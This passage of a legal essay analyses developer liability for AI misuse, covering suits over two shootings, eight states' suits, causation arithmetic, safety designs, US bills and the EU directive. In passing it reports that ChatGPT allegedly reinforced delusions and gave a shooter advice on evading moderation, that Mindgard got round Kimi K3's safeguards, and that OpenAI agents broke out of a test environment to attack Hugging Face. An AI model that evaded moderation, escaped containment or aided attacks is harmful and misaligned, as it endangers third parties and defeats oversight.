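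The aiding-and-abetting claim will be harder to prove, because closing an account is the opposite of helping its owner and describing violence is different from planning it. The plaintiffs could cite Judge Seeborg's view in *Bouck* that a company may know what its software has reviewed, but that was one judge's reading of advertisements he thought absurd on their face.

In the Florida widow's case, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man*, and a federal appeals court let the victims' relatives sue its publisher for aiding and abetting.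 The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the decision helps the widow show that instructions can lose constitutional protection, but not that OpenAI had the intent that defeated the publisher's defence.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims of either shooting. In the most important order so far, Judge Jacqueline Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the quotations from Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, apart from small redactions. OpenAI had cited privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on stored communications, but Corley noted that neither the Canadian police nor the provincial authorities had asked for secrecy. The plaintiffs therefore have the conversations before discovery, whereas most victims of a cloned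 voice would not have comparable records that early.

### The eight states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, including mass shootings. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also call these harms foreseeable and say OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests for safety. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

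The states rely on consumer protection laws, which suits a general-purpose product. A state that proves OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and it does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to strangers. But a deception claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers, so it fits misled parents of teenage users better than people shot by a user. A win for the states would also not directly compensate the shooting victims.

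Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, goes further. Its ten counts include negligence and strict liability as well as deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

Some of the allegations may be out of date. The Associated Press notes that they may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also notes that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has since found that some of that version's protections do not work as intended. A settlement could matter more than any ruling. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state.

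### What the model added

OpenAI publicly responded to the Florida State shooting by saying that ChatGPT merely gave the gunman factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). This is a causation argument that the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT if the gunman could have found the same facts in a search engine.

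The cloning tool gave Del Mastro's caller something he could not produce himself, her daughter's voice. A chatbot often supplies information that anyone can look up, and the question alone may not reveal what the answer is for. A student who wants to avoid the queue may ask when the campus cafeteria is busiest, and so may someone planning to shoot people there. The answer is the same, and nobody would call a chatbot defective for giving it. A classifier can recognise an undressed person in a picture, but it cannot identify the harmful request here unless the rest of the conversation reveals the purpose.

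A plaintiff therefore has to show that the model gave the misuser a capability he could not easily have got elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 people try to break into company networks with only a search engine and 20 succeed, while 30 of another 1,000 succeed with a chatbot's help. The chatbot accounts for ten of those 30 successes, so the chance that it made the difference for any one victim is one in three. This chance, the extra successes divided by all successes with the model, exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the success rate. The developer in this example therefore owes nothing, although it caused ten extra break-ins. If 50 people had succeeded with the chatbot, the developer would have caused 30 extra break-ins but might have to pay for all 50.

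Researchers can estimate these rates by giving some volunteers internet access and others internet access plus the model, then comparing how well they do. OpenAI ran such an experiment in 2024 with 100 biology experts and students, who worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, so a court would need a test of the model the defendant used.

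The result also depends on what counts as "elsewhere". If it includes every rival chatbot, the most careless company sets the standard. A fairer comparison would leave out sources that no careful developer would have provided, but a plaintiff would then have to prove which ones those are. Competing models can provide dangerous information. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the British security company Mindgard got round the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and obtained information about terrorist plots, assassinations and biological weapons.

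The added capability must also have contributed to the injury at issue. If Van Rootselaar did not use a printed gun, instructions for printing one caused none of the deaths. The plaintiffs have a better argument about the advice on evading OpenAI's moderation, because it may have kept her from being noticed and she could not have found it in a library. The alleged plan in the North Carolina case supports a stronger argument still, because the chatbot tailored it to one woman's husband and circumstances.

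None of this covers encouragement. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can agree with a frightened or angry person for hours, every night. The states' complaints are largely about this. If they are right, information was never the important contribution, and OpenAI's defence does not address their main claim. But it is much harder to establish what would have happened without the encouragement, because an expert can repeat a search but cannot recreate a person's state of mind. The best evidence would be a change over time, such as a user who first mentions violence as a fantasy and becomes more definite each time the chatbot approves. According to KIOA, an Iowa radio station, OpenAI says that its models repeatedly encouraged the two alleged gunmen mentioned in Florida's complaint to seek real-world support.

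### What a safer general-purpose model would do

A plaintiff who claims a design defect must still identify a reasonable alternative design. A general-purpose model has several possible alternatives, which work against different kinds of misuse.

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals cost almost nothing to run and work well when the request itself reveals the danger, but badly when it doesn't. A model that refuses anything that might conceivably help a criminal will also refuse legitimate requests from nurses, novelists and security engineers. An alternative design that refused the cafeteria question would clearly fail a risk-utility test.

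A classifier can check text as well as images. Users have more trouble arguing their way past it than past the model itself, and the developer can update it without retraining the model. It can also read a whole conversation, which helps when a user's purpose emerges slowly. But that purpose can be as ambiguous to a classifier as to the model, and criminals can split a task into requests that look innocent.

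Account monitoring looks for patterns across weeks of use, and a person then decides how to respond. Its limit is that the innocent people it flags can far outnumber the real attackers. If ten of 10 million users are planning an attack, and monitoring software catches nine of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000, it flags about 10,000 innocent people, or about 1,100 for each attacker it catches. A large company can afford to review them all. Reporting them all to the police would be intolerable, and would teach unhappy people not to confide in anyone. OpenAI says that it contacts the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to the Miami Herald, and that mental health experts help with borderline cases.

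The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can accept all of that. OpenAI's software had already found Van Rootselaar and its staff had read what she wrote, so the expensive work was done. The dispute is over what OpenAI should have done next. A reasonable company had options between a ban and a police report, such as checking whether she had opened another account or having an outside expert assess the conversations. Checking for another account would have cost little, and the reports suggest that she went on using the service.

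Restricted access suits skills that few people need. A developer can limit advanced hacking help to customers who prove they work in security without blocking much lawful use. In a case like Florida State, there is nothing comparable to restrict if the gunman's questions were ordinary.

The last candidate is removing dangerous material from the training data, and Moonshot provides recent figures on the effect. In October 2026 the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

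The effect was modest. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model kept about five sixths of its improvement over its predecessor. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got better results by filtering biological data, probably because biology depends on particular facts, whereas a model that writes good software has already learned most of what hacking requires. The score also doesn't measure what honest users lost. Security teams use the same skills to test their own networks, and some of them will now get worse help.

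These numbers would make it hard to hold a rival liable for leaving such material in. If real attacks resemble the test, a filtered model would have succeeded in about nine in ten cases where an unfiltered one did. A victim could show that the rival skipped a feasible precaution, but not that the precaution would probably have prevented her injury. Moonshot's removal of the material is still sensible as one layer of protection among several, especially for an open-weight model.

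### Strict liability, negligence or immunity

Scholars and legislators disagree about which rule should apply in such cases. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 for making developers strictly liable by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. His main concern is that ordinary damages give companies too little reason to prevent a catastrophe too large for any of them to pay for. He therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came from the same kind of failure.

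Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the developer could pay only $100 billion. At those odds, the unpaid $900 billion is an expected loss of $90 million. If there is also a one-in-five chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, punitive damages of $450 million for that accident would make the developer take the whole risk into account.

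The arithmetic is sound, but a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $5 million of harm, a $450 million punitive award would be 90 times the compensation. The proposal would therefore need at least a new statute and perhaps a change in constitutional law.

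Strict liability fits downstream misuse less well than accidents. Courts usually ask whether an activity is in common use, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, though Weil can answer that very few companies train them. A criminal's involvement does not always defeat the claim. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives, and Alaska's highest court held its owner liable because the risk of explosion was what made the store dangerous. Ordinary answers to ordinary questions are not dangerous in this way. Under strict liability, the Florida widow would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove that ChatGPT made a difference, which is her hardest task.

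Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey took a more cautious approach in a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND. They concluded that tort law, and negligence in particular, already exposes developers to substantial liability, that it is not yet clear how courts will resolve many of the details, and that developers can reduce their exposure by adopting the industry's best safety practices. Under this approach, a jury would decide whether OpenAI handled one flagged account reasonably. Juries are used to questions like that, but not to judging the design of a whole model. The uncertainty the primer describes is hardest on small developers, who cannot afford the litigation needed to resolve it.

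Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) bill, introduced in June 2025, would make developers immune from civil suits over errors that professionals such as doctors or lawyers make while using a model for a client, unless the developer was reckless or dishonest. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the specification that sets out how the model should behave and a model card that describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where it fails.

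Giving developers immunity in exchange for disclosure is reasonable when professionals use their models to serve clients. A doctor can read a model card, judge the risk and carry malpractice insurance. This immunity would make no difference to the Tumbler Ridge suits, because the shooter was not a professional serving a client. Extending it to cover misuse would be a mistake, since the people at risk are strangers who can do nothing with the disclosed information. Disclosure could help them as evidence, because a developer that had published a known weakness could not later call its misuse unforeseeable, but immunity would remove that benefit.

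### The bills before Congress

The bill closest to existing product liability law is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the product-or-speech question that *Garcia* left to later courts. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the federal Attorney General, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* by the American law firm Leake Andersson, so states could give victims more protection.

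Developers are still judged mostly on whether they took reasonable care. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That objection is overstated if courts already apply much the same test, though creating a single federal claim would probably lead to more lawsuits.

The bill's protection for people who don't use the product is less clear. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) puts developers' duties under the heading "harm to business or consumer", so a company could argue that they don't cover a pupil shot by a ChatGPT user. But courts give headings little weight, and product liability has long protected bystanders.

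In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had misused the agents. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains that the main federal hacking law fits the case badly because prosecutors have to prove that somebody knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. One lawyer he quotes thinks a company can use that excuse only once, because after its agents have hacked someone, it knows what they can do.

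At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that such agents are products and that their makers should pay for the damage. He and Senator Chris Murphy have put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley said it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. 葉 describes a lower threshold for developers, who would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking and had not taken reasonable precautions against it.

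"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and criminal punishment for negligence is unusual. The standard would also be easy to meet, because every developer of a model that is good at programming knows it can hack. Liability would then depend entirely on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. People could sue over downstream hacking without proving that the developer knew of the criminal, which is much more than *Taamneh* allows. But they would still need to show that the missing precaution would have stopped the attack, which may be hard, judging by Moonshot's figures.

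*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, asked Congress for more. He recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected with AI cyberattacks, and a right for victims to sue under the hacking law when an AI agent commits such an attack. Limiting strict liability to severe harm avoids some of the objections to Weil's broader version. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act in the House that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. These proposals have the same January deadline as the NO FAKES bill.

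### The European directive

The European Union has already enacted a strict-liability rule, the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products. The new directive therefore does not cover a chatbot launched in 2024, but it may cover a new model released under the same name or a substantially changed version of the old one.

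The directive treats software as a product whether the company supplies it on a disc, as a download or as a service on its servers. It does not treat information, such as the contents of an e-book or media file, as a product. A developer will argue that a chatbot's answers are information. The better view is probably that the model is the software and its answers are how it performs, but no court has had the chance to decide.

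Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after release, and the needs of its intended users. This resembles the consumer-expectations test more than the risk-utility test, and a claimant need not prove carelessness or name a better design. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the directive's preamble limits this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A developer would argue that using a product to plan a murder is clearly unreasonable.

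Other provisions favour the claimant. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the company still owes the whole amount. That would spare Del Mastro the American risk of collecting only the company's small share, but the directive does not cover her kind of damage.

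| Harm | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Death or injury in an attack that a chatbot helped to plan | Covered, if the victim proves a defect and causation |
| Depression that a doctor diagnoses after a sexual deepfake | Covered |
| Humiliation or a damaged reputation after a sexual deepfake | Not covered |
| Ransom paid after a cloned-voice call | Not covered: purely financial |
| Arup's loss to a faked video call | Not covered: purely financial |
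| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes | Covered, if they were not used for work |
| A vote cast because of a faked speech | Not covered |

The directive thus misses most of the harm that deepfakes do. It fits the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where a defect is hard to prove, much better than a nudified photograph, where the defect is obvious but the damage is usually distress. Victims it leaves out must rely on national law or on the EU's data protection rules, which allow compensation for distress when a company unlawfully processes someone's personal data, including photographs. British victims cannot use the directive, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 version, does not clearly cover software.
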